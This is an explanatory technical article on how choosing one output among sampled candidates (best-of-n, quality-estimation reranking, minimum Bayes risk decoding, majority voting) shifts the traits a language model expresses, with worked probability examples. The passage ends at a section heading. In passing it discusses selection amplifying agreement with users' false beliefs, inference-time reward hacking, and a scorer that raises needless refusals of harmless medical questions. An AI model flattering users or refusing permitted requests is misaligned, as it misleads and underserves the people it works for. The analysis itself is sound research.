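# How selection among sampled outputs shifts the values a language model expresses

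## Choosing one output from several samples

A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that could follow a prompt, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Developers often sample several answers, pick one by some rule, and discard the rest. The rule may use a second model that scores the answers, a metric of translation quality, or a count of which answer came up most often. Selection does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its probabilities. But the selected answers can differ from ordinary ones in more than quality. They may flatter the user more often, or use "he" where the original text left gender open.

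The *base distribution* gives the probability that a model produces each possible output in a single unfiltered sample. The *candidate pool* is the set of n outputs that a developer samples for one prompt, and the *selector* is whatever decides which candidate to keep.

### Greedy decoding and sampling

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these steps, as Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, set out:

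p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many runs, each output appears roughly in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at every step, so it returns the same output every time.

Greedy decoding does not always produce the most probable output overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has two equally likely continuations while B has only one. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces an output with probability 0.3, while the output that starts with B has probability 0.4.

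The most probable output is also not necessarily typical of the distribution. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, describe translation models that spread probability almost evenly over many reasonable translations, so that even the most probable one has very little probability. In such models, the most probable translation is often an empty string. Eikema and Aziz trained their models on at most 5.9 million sentence pairs, and current chat models may not have the empty-string problem, but the most probable output can be atypical in any distribution over long texts.

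Developers can also change the token probabilities before sampling, for instance by lowering the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. These settings are part of the base distribution, so they must be the same for selected and unselected outputs when the two are compared. Otherwise, the comparison will mix the effect of the selector with that of the temperature.

### Selection by score

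Best-of-n sampling is the simplest selector. A developer samples n candidates, has a reward model give each a score r, and keeps the candidate with the highest:

ŷ = argmax over i = 1, …, n of r(x, yᵢ)

Some authors call this procedure rejection sampling or reranking. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe it as a widely used way to align a model's outputs at inference time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) stresses that n determines how strongly the procedure optimizes for the score, with a large n concentrating the outputs on high-scoring responses that are rare under the base distribution.

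The reward model itself learns from comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard statistical treatment, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It supposes that every response has a hidden quality, and that the chance of an annotator preferring response w to response l depends only on the gap between the two:

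P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the weights until the predicted probabilities best fit the annotators' choices. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt, and best-of-n needs only that comparison.

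A comparison records which response an annotator preferred, but not why. Liu and colleagues illustrate their notation with an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries over the responses of 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. A reward model that learns from many such pairs may therefore come to score length and caution highly in their own right. The basic formula also assumes that all annotators share one underlying preference. When they disagree, a single score blends their views in a way that depends on who did the labelling.

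Developers can have a language model make the comparisons instead of human annotators. This costs far less, but any of that model's biases can pass into the reward model. Developers can also skip the reward model and have a judge model score the candidates directly.

Translation has scorers of its own. A quality estimation (QE) metric takes a source text s and a translation y and returns a quality score, without a reference translation to compare against. Reranking with a QE metric q follows the same steps as best-of-n:

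ŷ = argmax over i = 1, …, n of q(s, yᵢ)

A typical learned metric is trained on human ratings of individual translations, whereas a reward model is trained on choices between pairs. The developers of the metric MetricX-25 started from a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). They first trained it on overall quality scores that annotators had given to translations in the yearly WMT evaluation campaigns. They then mixed in ratings made under the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, in which annotators mark individual errors and grade their severity. Some metrics can work with or without a reference. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of the translation model TranslateGemma used MetricX-24 as a QE metric by passing it an empty reference. MetricX-24 scores translations from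 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so a reranker that uses it keeps the translation with the lowest score.

### Selection by agreement

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the samples with each other. It needs a utility metric u(y, h), which measures how good candidate h would be if y were the correct answer. In translation this can be any evaluation metric that compares a translation with a reference. Nobody knows the correct answer at the time of decoding, so the method treats every sample in turn as if it were correct, and keeps the candidate with the highest average utility:

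ŷ = argmax over candidates h of (1/n) × [u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(yₙ, h)]

The name comes from statistics, where "risk" means expected error, and minimising expected error is equivalent to maximising expected utility. In translation, the method picks the candidate closest to the other probable translations, where the utility function u defines "closest".

This formula uses the samples both as candidates and as evidence about what a correct answer might look like. Bertsch and colleagues point out that these uses call for different samples, since the evidence should represent the whole distribution while the candidates should be good. Using separate sets also saves computation. When Eikema and Aziz used the same 405 samples for both purposes, each sentence took 405², or 164,025, utility computations. Scoring 1,005 candidates against only 100 samples took 100,500 and gave higher metric scores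 on every language pair they tried.

Majority voting is MBR decoding with a very strict utility: 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. The average utility of a candidate is then simply the share of samples that match it, and the most frequent answer wins:

â = argmax over answers a of the number of samples i with aᵢ = a

Self-consistency is a form of voting in which the model writes out its reasoning before each final answer, and only the final answers count as votes. If utility is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, an answer's expected utility equals its probability, so with enough samples voting converges on the most probable answer. Long free text rarely repeats word for word, so translation researchers use utilities that give partial credit for similar text.

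Selection can also combine score and agreement. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) describes a vote in which each sample is weighted in proportion to its reward, and proposes a more elaborate method.

### An invented pool of four answers

Suppose a user asks a model to translate the Turkish sentence "O iyi bir doktor." The pronoun "o" has no gender, so the model must choose which English pronoun to use. The developer draws four samples. The scores in the table are made up, except those in the last two columns, which follow from the sentences. The utility for MBR decoding is the fraction of their five words that two sentences share.

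| Candidate | Reward model | QE metric | Average word overlap | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is a good doctor. | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 2 of 4 |
| He is a good doctor. | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 2 of 4 |
| She is a good doctor. | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1 of 4 |
| They are a good doctor. | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1 of 4 |

Best-of-n keeps "They are a good doctor", perhaps because the annotators behind this reward model liked neutral wording. The QE metric gives that sentence its lowest score, as slightly awkward English, and reranking keeps "She is a good doctor" by a margin of 0.02. MBR decoding keeps "He is a good doctor". That sentence matches itself and its duplicate fully, and shares four of its five words with the "she" sentence and three with the "they" sentence, so its average overlap is (1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.85. Majority voting also keeps the "he" sentence, which has two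 votes to one for each of the others. The reward-weighted vote keeps it too, because the two "he" samples add up to 1.0 against 0.9 for "they".

The model and the samples were the same in every case. If the second sample had been "she", voting would have returned "she" as well. We can therefore learn little from a single pool about what a selector does in general, and any measurement has to average over many pools and prompts.

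### Trait rates and value shift

Talk of the "values" of a model can suggest something hidden inside it. What researchers can count is narrower. They choose a trait that an output either shows or does not show, such as agreement with a user's false belief or use of a masculine pronoun where the source has none. They then fix a set of prompts and a way to detect the trait, either human readers or a classifier. The *trait rate* is the share of outputs that show the trait, and the *value shift* is a difference between two such rates:

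value shift = trait rate among selected outputs − trait rate under the base distribution

If 20% of single samples agree with a user's false belief and 35% of selected outputs do, the value shift is +15 percentage points. The direction and possible size of such shifts depend on how the trait relates to the selector's scores. Estimating the base rate takes almost no extra work, because the candidates are themselves samples from the base distribution. In the pool above, the masculine rate is two in four.

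Developers already report trait rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within what OpenAI's safety policies allow. OpenAI built the test from difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average use, so the rate applies only to that set of prompts. It also tested the model without system-level safeguards. A selector would add another layer on top of the model, so a rate measured on the model alone may not hold for the outputs a selector keeps.

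Greedy decoding is a poor baseline for such measurements because its output, though reproducible, doesn't reflect the base distribution. Suppose the base distribution for the Turkish sentence is 50% "he", 25% "she" and 25% "they". Single samples have a masculine rate of 50%, but greedy decoding picks "He" as the first token every time, for a rate of 100%. A selector that kept a candidate at random would leave the base rate unchanged, but compared with greedy decoding it would seem to halve the masculine rate. Majority voting over a large pool would return "he" nearly every time, so a study with a greedy baseline would report almost no change, even though the shift from the base distribution is close to +50 points.

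### Where developers use selection

Some consumer products use extra computation to pursue several lines of work at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model run with parallel computation. Since December 2025, Google's Gemini app has had a mode that explores several hypotheses at once (Doshi, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, 2025). Neither company has said that these modes keep one complete answer and discard the others. In its developer documentation, OpenAI says only that the pro mode of its newer models "aggregates the model work" behind the final answer, which could mean choosing, merging or both. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version's, and runs separate tests where it judges that the setting could matter. This in effect assumes that aggregation has very little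 influence on how often the model shows most of the relevant traits.

The benefit of choosing among several samples is easiest to see in tasks with checkable answers. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. A selector that always recognized a correct answer could therefore reach 99.2% with four samples. Real selectors have to choose without knowing the answer. *CodeMonkeys*, a system for fixing software bugs, samples many candidate edits to a codebase, has the model write tests, scores the edits by the tests they pass, and then uses a final run of the model to choose among them.

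Selection is common enough in machine translation to complicate the rankings. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) reports automatic scores for that year's competition, but warns that they might favour systems that rerank with quality estimation metrics or minimum Bayes risk decoding. It says that human evaluation will decide the official ranking.

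Developers can also use selection before releasing a model, by sampling several outputs, keeping the best-scoring ones and training on them. This makes the shift part of the new model's base distribution. In Constitutional AI, a related training method that Liu and colleagues summarise, a model generates two responses, an AI evaluator picks one, and these choices train a reward model or the language model itself. TranslateGemma's developers used their QE metric as one of several reward models in reinforcement learning, which also trains a scorer's preferences into the weights.

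### Intended and unintended shifts

Many value shifts are deliberate. A developer who trains a reward model to score harmful answers low, and then keeps the highest-scoring of sixteen candidates, wants a lower rate of harmful answers. Other shifts are unintended. Bertsch and colleagues collect examples from MBR decoding, which inherits the biases of its utility metric. With BLEU, which counts matching word sequences, it favours shorter sentences. With COMET, a learned metric that is not sensitive enough to names and numbers, it makes more errors in both.

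The formula for value shift is the same whether or not the developer intended the shift, so the measurement alone cannot distinguish intended shifts from unintended ones. One selector can cause both at once. For example, a scorer that penalizes harmful answers may also penalize frank answers to harmless medical questions. Best-of-n would then lower the rate of harmful answers but raise the rate of needless refusals. An evaluation that tracked only harmful answers would show the improvement and miss the added refusals.

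## What the mathematics predicts when a scorer picks the winner

For best-of-n, a short probability argument gives the exact value shift for any trait and any scorer. It uses only the scorer's ranking of the possible responses to a prompt.

### How selection reweights the base distribution

The *reward quantile* of a response y, written U(y), is the share of the base distribution that the scorer rates no higher than y. A response with a reward quantile of 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of single samples. If no two responses tie, the quantiles of single samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each tenth of that range contains a tenth of the samples.

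Suppose that the first of n candidates is y. It wins if each of the other n − 1 candidates scores lower. The candidates are independent and each scores lower with probability U(y), so y wins with probability U(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The winner could equally have come up in any of the n positions, which gives

P(selected output is y) = n × U(y)ⁿ⁻¹ × P(y)

where P(y) is the probability of y under the base distribution. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of each response by a weight, n × Uⁿ⁻¹. With four candidates the weight is 4 for the top-scoring response, 0.5 for the median response and 0.06 for a response at the lower quartile. Responses above a quantile of 0.63 become more likely and all others less likely. With sixteen candidates the dividing line moves up to 0.83, and the median response becomes about 2,000 times rarer than in single samples.

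To get from weights to trait rates, let g(y) be 1 if y shows the trait and 0 if it does not. The trait rate among selected outputs is the average of g times the weight, or n × E[g × Uⁿ⁻¹], where E is the average over the base distribution. Because the quantiles spread evenly, Uⁿ⁻¹ has an average of 1/n, and subtracting the base trait rate leaves a covariance:

value shift = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded measure of behaviour, and go on to test its prediction on agreement with users' false beliefs. In words, selection makes a trait more common if the responses that show it have, on average, higher weights than the responses that do not. For a trait with base rate p, the formula becomes

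value shift = p × (1 − p) × (average weight with the trait − average weight without it)

With two candidates, the shift simplifies to p × (1 − p) × (2w − 1), where p is the base rate of the trait and w is the chance that the scorer ranks a random response with the trait above a random one without it. These two numbers determine the shift for best-of-2 exactly. For larger n they are not enough, because the weights depend more and more on the top of the ranking.

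The proof assumes that the pool never has two top-scoring candidates. This is reasonable for long answers but not for short ones. Take the Turkish sentence from the previous section, with 50% "he", 25% "she" and 25% "they", and the reward model that ranks "they" first and "he" last. For four candidates the formula above gives "probabilities" that add up to 1.67, because it counts a win more than once when identical sentences tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact version for a finite set of outputs with distinct scores:

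P(selected output is y) = U(y)ⁿ − U⁻(y)ⁿ

Here U⁻(y) is the share of the base distribution that scores strictly lower than y. The first term is the chance that no candidate scores higher than y, and the second subtracts the chance that all of them score lower. For the Turkish sentence, this gives "he" 6% of the time, "she" 25% and "they" 68%, so the masculine rate falls by 44 points.

Different texts can also tie, for instance when a judge model gives whole-number grades from 1 to 10. If the developer breaks such ties at random, the covariance formula still works as long as tied responses are spread evenly over the range of quantiles they share.

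### Two traits with the same base rate

Suppose that 30% of single samples show a trait, and that these responses become steadily more common towards the top of the ranking. Specifically, let their reward quantiles have density 2u, where u runs from 0 to 1. At quantile u, the share of responses with the trait is then 0.3 × 2u = 0.6u: none at the very bottom, 30% in the middle and 60% at the top. The rate among selected outputs is

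0.3 × ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ × 2u du = 0.6n / (n + 1)

Now take a second trait, also with a base rate of 30%, whose quantiles have density 12u²(1 − u). Responses with this trait are most common about two-thirds of the way up the ranking and absent at both ends. This might describe answers that hedge, if the scorer rates them above plainly bad answers but below the best ones. The same integral gives

3.6n / ((n + 2)(n + 3))

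| Number of candidates | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base rate) | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% |
| 4 | 48% | 34% |
| 16 | 56% | 17% |
| 64 | 59% | 5% |
| Limit for very large n | 60% | 0% |

The first trait's rate rises by 18 points as the number of candidates goes from one to four, but by only 11 more from four to sixty-four. It can never pass 60%, because that is the trait's share among the highest-scoring responses. In general, as the number of candidates grows, a trait's rate approaches its share at the top of the ranking, whatever its share lower down.

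The frequency of the second trait rises and then falls as the pool grows. Two or three candidates raise it by 6 points, six bring it back to exactly 30%, and larger pools make the trait rare. An experimenter who tried only n = 6 would find no shift. Average scores would not reveal the reversal either. Responses with this trait have a mean reward quantile of 0.6, against 0.5 for all responses, so the scorer favours the trait on average, even though best-of-64 almost removes it.

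A trait's share can change direction more than once as n grows. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe best-of-n by the same density, n uⁿ⁻¹, and state a theorem that would rule this out. They study true reward, but their theorem applies to any bounded, non-negative quantity, and says that its average either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. The theorem is too broad. Suppose a trait appears in every response between the 50th and 80th percentiles and in every response in the top 1%, and nowhere else. Its base rate is 31%. Best-of-3 raises its share to 42%, best-of-16 lowers it to 18%, and best-of-64 raises it again to 47%. The theorem's conclusion does hold for traits whose share rises or falls steadily across the ranking, or changes direction only once. That probably covers many traits of interest,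 but an experimenter would have to check.

These examples show that extrapolating from one pool size to another is risky, because a measurement at n = 4 mostly reflects the upper half of the ranking, while one at n = 64 mostly reflects the top few percent. Someone who has base samples with scores and trait labels can estimate the whole curve, though the estimate for large n will rest on few responses.

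### Limits on any shift

Selection can only return what the model has sampled, so a response with probability zero under the base distribution will never be selected, whatever the scorer or the number of candidates. For all other responses, the weight n × Uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make an event at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample.

The candidate pool sets a slightly tighter limit. Best-of-n can return a response with the trait only if at least one candidate shows it. If the base rate is p, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the selected rate cannot be higher. A scorer reaches this limit if it ranks every response with the trait above every response without it. When all n candidates show the trait, best-of-n must return it, so the rate cannot fall below pⁿ. For a base rate of 30% and four candidates, the selected rate must lie between 0.8% and 76%,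 whatever the scorer.

The upper limit protects against very rare outputs. If one sample in a million contains a dangerous instruction, best-of-64 will return one at most 64 times in a million. The protection is weak for moderately rare outputs. A trait with a base rate of 1% can reach 15% with 16 candidates and 47% with 64.

Selection also cannot change the rate for a prompt if every response shows the trait or none does, since the factor p × (1 − p) is then zero. The average base rate over many prompts is therefore weak evidence of how far selection could move it. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs in 30% of all samples. If it always agrees on three prompts in ten and never on the other seven, no selector can change the rate. If it agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, best-of-4 could move the rate anywhere from below 1% to 76%. Researchers need several samples per prompt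 to tell these cases apart.

Shapira and colleagues also note that a model which answers confidently, regardless of what the user believes, leaves almost nothing to amplify. For best-of-n, this holds only while n is small compared with 1/p, where p is the chance that a sample agrees with the user's false belief. If a model agrees in 1% of samples, its agreement has very little variance, but picking the best of 64 samples can still raise the rate to as much as 47%.

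### KL divergence and what it leaves out

Papers on best-of-n usually report how far it moves a model as a KL divergence. This measure takes the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each output's probability, and averages it over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Under best-of-n the factor is n × Uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log U among selected outputs. That average is −1/n, which gives

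KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The second column of the table gives its values. The third gives the largest shift, up or down, that best-of-n could cause in any trait. The fourth applies the limit from the pool to a trait with a base rate of 1%.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Largest possible shift (points) | Highest possible rate for a 1% trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 47 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 78 | 15% |
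| 64 | 3.17 | 92 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99 | over 99.9% |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which several earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the set of outputs is finite, and they show how loose it can get. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two outputs with equal probability and the scorer rates one higher. Selection can at most make the higher-rated output certain, which doubles its probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing as n increases.

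The formula is less accurate when the pool contains more duplicates. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For sixteen candidates and outputs no likelier than one in ten thousand, the error is below 0.05 nats. The error grows without limit once the top-scoring output is likely enough to appear many times in the pool. They also tested prompts on a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. For "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already quite inaccurate at about twenty candidates.

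*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to more realistic scorers that can give different responses the same score. The formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores form a continuous range. No language model strictly meets this condition, but long free-form answers should come close because each has a tiny probability.

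Selection can change one trait a lot while the KL divergence stays small, because KL counts all changes in probability together, wherever they fall. Beirami and colleagues describe a small divergence as a sign that the model largely keeps its capabilities, but it doesn't show that the values the model expresses have changed little. Suppose a model writes "he" in half of its translations of some text and "she" in the other half. A selector that always keeps "he", and otherwise leaves the wording as it was, doubles the probability of every translation with "he". The masculine rate rises from 50% to 100%, while the KL divergence is 0.69 nats, however long the text.

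Smaller shifts require even less divergence. Moving a trait from 30% to 48%, as best-of-4 does with the first trait above, requires only 0.07 nats if nothing else changes. Best-of-4 produces nine times that divergence. In general, no trait can shift by more than the square root of half the KL divergence (Pinsker's inequality), so even 0.01 nats allows a shift of up to 7 percentage points. Mroueh derives the sharper limits for best-of-n in the third column of the table. Under these, best-of-2, with a divergence of about 0.19 nats, can shift a trait by up to 25 points.

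A large divergence does not necessarily mean that a trait has shifted. If a trait has nothing to do with the scorer's ranking, its covariance with every power of U is zero and its rate stays the same for any n. At n = 16, the two invented traits have the same KL divergence, 1.84 nats, but one has risen by 26 points and the other has fallen by 13. The *win rate*, another common measure, is the chance that the scorer prefers a selected output to a fresh single sample. Beirami and colleagues show that it is at most n/(n + 1), or 80% for four candidates. When ties are negligible, it depends only on n, so it cannot show which traits accompanied the higher scores either.

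### How reinforcement learning differs

Developers more often use a reward model in training than in selection. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, they adjust the model's weights to raise the average reward, with a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model. If training found the best possible solution for each prompt, the new probability of a response would be

P_β(y) = P(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

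where r is the reward, β sets how strongly training pursues it, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This also reweights the base distribution, and Shapira and colleagues prove the matching theorem: the value shift is the covariance between the trait and exp(β × r), divided by Z. (They use it to derive a corrected reward that prevents the shift.) So in both cases high-scoring responses gain probability at the expense of low-scoring ones. The difference is that best-of-n uses ranks and reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

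The results can be very similar when scores have no extreme values. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is set so that the KL divergence equals that of best-of-4, the first invented trait rises to 48.2%, compared with 48.0% under best-of-4. The second rises to 31.7%, compared with 34.3%.

Rare high scores can make reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling shift a trait in opposite directions. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every response with the trait scores 1, while the others usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose 30% of the base model's responses have the trait, and 1% of those without it get the high score. If the high score is 2, reinforcement learning with β = 1 raises the trait to 52%. If it is 10, the trait falls to 0.5%, because the few high-scoring responses now have enormous weights. Best-of-4 returns the trait 74%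 of the time in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the scores, which doesn't change. The direction of the shift under reinforcement learning can also depend on β. When the high score is 10, weak training (large β) makes the trait more common, while strong training (small β) makes it rare.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) show in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for continuous scores without ties, the two methods agree exactly only if the reward is a linear function of the logarithm of the reward quantile. Scores would then have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. A bell-shaped distribution does not follow this pattern, and there is no particular reason to expect a trained reward model's scores to follow this pattern either.

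Approximate agreement between best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning is easier to get, though the proofs need strong assumptions. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof. It assumes that the model draws every token independently, that the reward of a text is the sum of the rewards for its tokens, and that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the text. Under these assumptions, the two methods converge as texts get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar allow each token to depend on a fixed number of preceding ones, with rewards that add up over neighbouring stretches of text.

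There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to value shifts. First, at a divergence of 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token answer would take e⁵⁰ candidates, or about 5 × 10²¹. Second, Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove convergence only for the divergence *per token*, so the total over a long answer can stay well above zero. A single trait, as in the pronoun example, may need only a fraction of a nat to change completely.

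Yang and colleagues also show, without these assumptions, that any method that stays within the same KL limit as ideal reinforcement learning and earns nearly the same average reward must have nearly the same distribution of outputs. How close the distributions must be depends on the gap in reward multiplied by the strength of the optimization. This guarantee is loose for trait rates, since a remaining divergence of 0.02 nats still allows a difference of 10 percentage points. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-n and the reinforcement learning solution offer almost the same trade-off between win rate and KL, although their output probabilities can be very different.

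A developer can also bring selection closer to the exponential formula by changing the selector. *Soft best-of-n* draws the winner from the pool at random, with probabilities proportional to an exponential of the score, instead of always keeping the top candidate. For bounded rewards, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the method's average reward approaches that of ideal reinforcement learning, with a relative error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The method needs a larger pool when the exponential strongly favours the top scores. An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives some empirical support for applying findings about one method to the other. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the same sampled responses did not change one main finding, about how the best achievable true reward grows with the number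 of comparisons used to train the reward model. This evidence concerns average reward, though, and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that involves no training.

Real training departs further from the formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on models from the GPT-3 series. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a comparable effect, and true reward, including its eventual decline, followed a different equation under each method. They advise against using KL to compare how much each method optimizes, and found the methods more alike when they plotted true reward against proxy reward. Researchers comparing value shifts should therefore probably match the two methods on proxy reward, though even this will not make the trait rates equal.

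The direction of a shift under one method best predicts its direction under another when the trait becomes steadily more common towards the top of the ranking. Any method that gives higher-scoring responses larger weights, including best-of-n and the ideal form of reinforcement learning, will then raise the trait's rate. If the trait is most common partway up the ranking, one of these two methods can raise its rate while the other lowers it. In either case, the size of a shift under one method should not be assumed to hold for the other.

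Best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by at most n, but the exponential weights from training have no fixed ceiling, so strong training could in principle make a one-in-a-million response the usual one. Training also changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a model that has learned to agree with users on some prompts may start to do so on others where it never did before. Best-of-n cannot change the view expressed on a prompt if all the samples share it.

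## Selection by agreement and the loss of variety

Best-of-n pushes a model's outputs towards whatever an outside scorer rates highly. Majority voting has no scorer, but it can also shift the values a model expresses, because it favours the answer the model already gives most often. This can turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer.

### How voting sharpens a lean

Suppose a model answers a question with A in 60% of samples and B in 40%. A developer draws an odd number n of samples and returns the more common answer. A wins with probability

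P(A wins) = sum over all k > n/2 of C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. With five samples, the chances of three, four and five As are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.683.

| Samples per vote | A returned | B returned | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 1.92 |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 1.76 |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 1.35 |
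| 101 | 98% | 2% | 1.04 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. It is 2 when both answers are equally common and 1 when only one appears. If 1,000 people ask the question, about 400 of them will read answer B if each receives a single sample, compared with about 20 if each receives the winner of a 101-sample vote.

As the number of samples grows, rare answers disappear from the vote's results much sooner than answers in a near-tie. An answer with a 10% share and a single rival wins a five-sample vote 0.9% of the time and a 25-sample vote less than once in a million times. A 52/48 split becomes only about 66/34 even with 101 samples.

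The direction of the shift depends on which way the model leans on each prompt, so an average over prompts can hide it. Suppose a model leans 60/40 towards the permissive answer on half the prompts and 60/40 towards the restrictive answer on the other half. The average rate of the permissive answer is 50% both before and after the vote, so the value shift is zero, even though each prompt now gets nearly the same answer every time.

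### What counts as the same answer

Before counting votes, a developer has to decide which answers are the same. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues describe voting as counting normalised answers, so that "0.5" and "1/2" can be counted together. When the answers are opinions, how they are grouped can determine which one wins.

Suppose a model is asked whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and 40% of its samples say no, 30% favour a charge at peak hours, and 30% favour a charge all day. If the pool is large, a vote among the three answers will almost always return "no charge". If the developer first merges the two kinds of charge into one answer, the vote returns a charge.

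MBR decoding makes merging a matter of degree. Let the utility be 1 for identical answers, 0.8 between B1 and B2, and 0 between A and either of them. In a large pool, the average utilities are

- A: 0.4 × 1 = 0.40
- B1: 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.54
- B2: the same, 0.54

MBR decoding therefore returns one of the two charges. It lowers the rate of "no charge" from 40% to almost zero, while voting on the same samples raises it to almost 100%. One of the charges would win whenever their similarity to each other was above one third.

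Neither result is obviously better. Most samples support some kind of charge, so critics could object that voting splits a majority, as happens in elections with two similar candidates. But someone who thinks a peak-hour charge is very different from an all-day one could reply that "no charge" was the most common answer. A developer who chooses a utility metric takes a side in this dispute, knowingly or not.

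Most utility metrics also compare wording rather than stances. Such a metric would rate "The city should charge drivers" and "The city should not charge drivers" as very similar, because they differ by one word. Suppose the metric gives A a similarity of t with each of the B answers. The average utility of A becomes 0.4 + 0.6t and that of each B answer 0.54 + 0.4t, so A is selected again once t exceeds 0.7.

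MBR decoding can also favour an answer that few samples give. Suppose 45% of samples argue for one side, 45% argue for the other, and 10% set out both. If the opposing answers have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and the balanced answer has a similarity of 0.7 to each of them, the average similarity to all the samples is 0.61 for a one-sided answer and 0.73 for the balanced one. MBR decoding would then choose the balanced answer almost every time, while voting would almost never choose it.

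Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an example where such a compromise is clearly a mistake. A customer's router keeps failing, and the prompt asks for either repair steps or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR decoding picks a candidate that mixes the two. To measure how common the problem is, they built 3,000 candidate pools in which the responses varied in communicative purpose (such as informing or asking), emotion or format. They then checked how often the winner matched the candidate that MBR decoding would have chosen from only the responses of the winner's type. It did in 36% of cases with BERTScore, a metric that compares texts by their learned representations, and in 48% with BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings.

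Three changes to the utility that each give more weight to samples of the candidate's own type made the winners much more typical of their type. They also raised win rates on general instruction-following tests by up to 13.7 percentage points. These changes should make bland compromises less common but would not protect minority views, because the largest group still tends to win.

No published study appears to measure directly how often MBR decoding drops a minority viewpoint. Eikema and colleagues come closest, but they tested whether a winner represents its own group well and did not compare each group's share of the wins with its share of the samples. A fairly simple direct test would be to sample many answers to contested questions, label each answer's stance, run MBR decoding on repeated pools, and compare the stance shares before and after. The test would need several utility metrics,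 because the driver-charge example shows that two metrics can shift the same stance in opposite directions.

### Why agreement helps when there is one right answer

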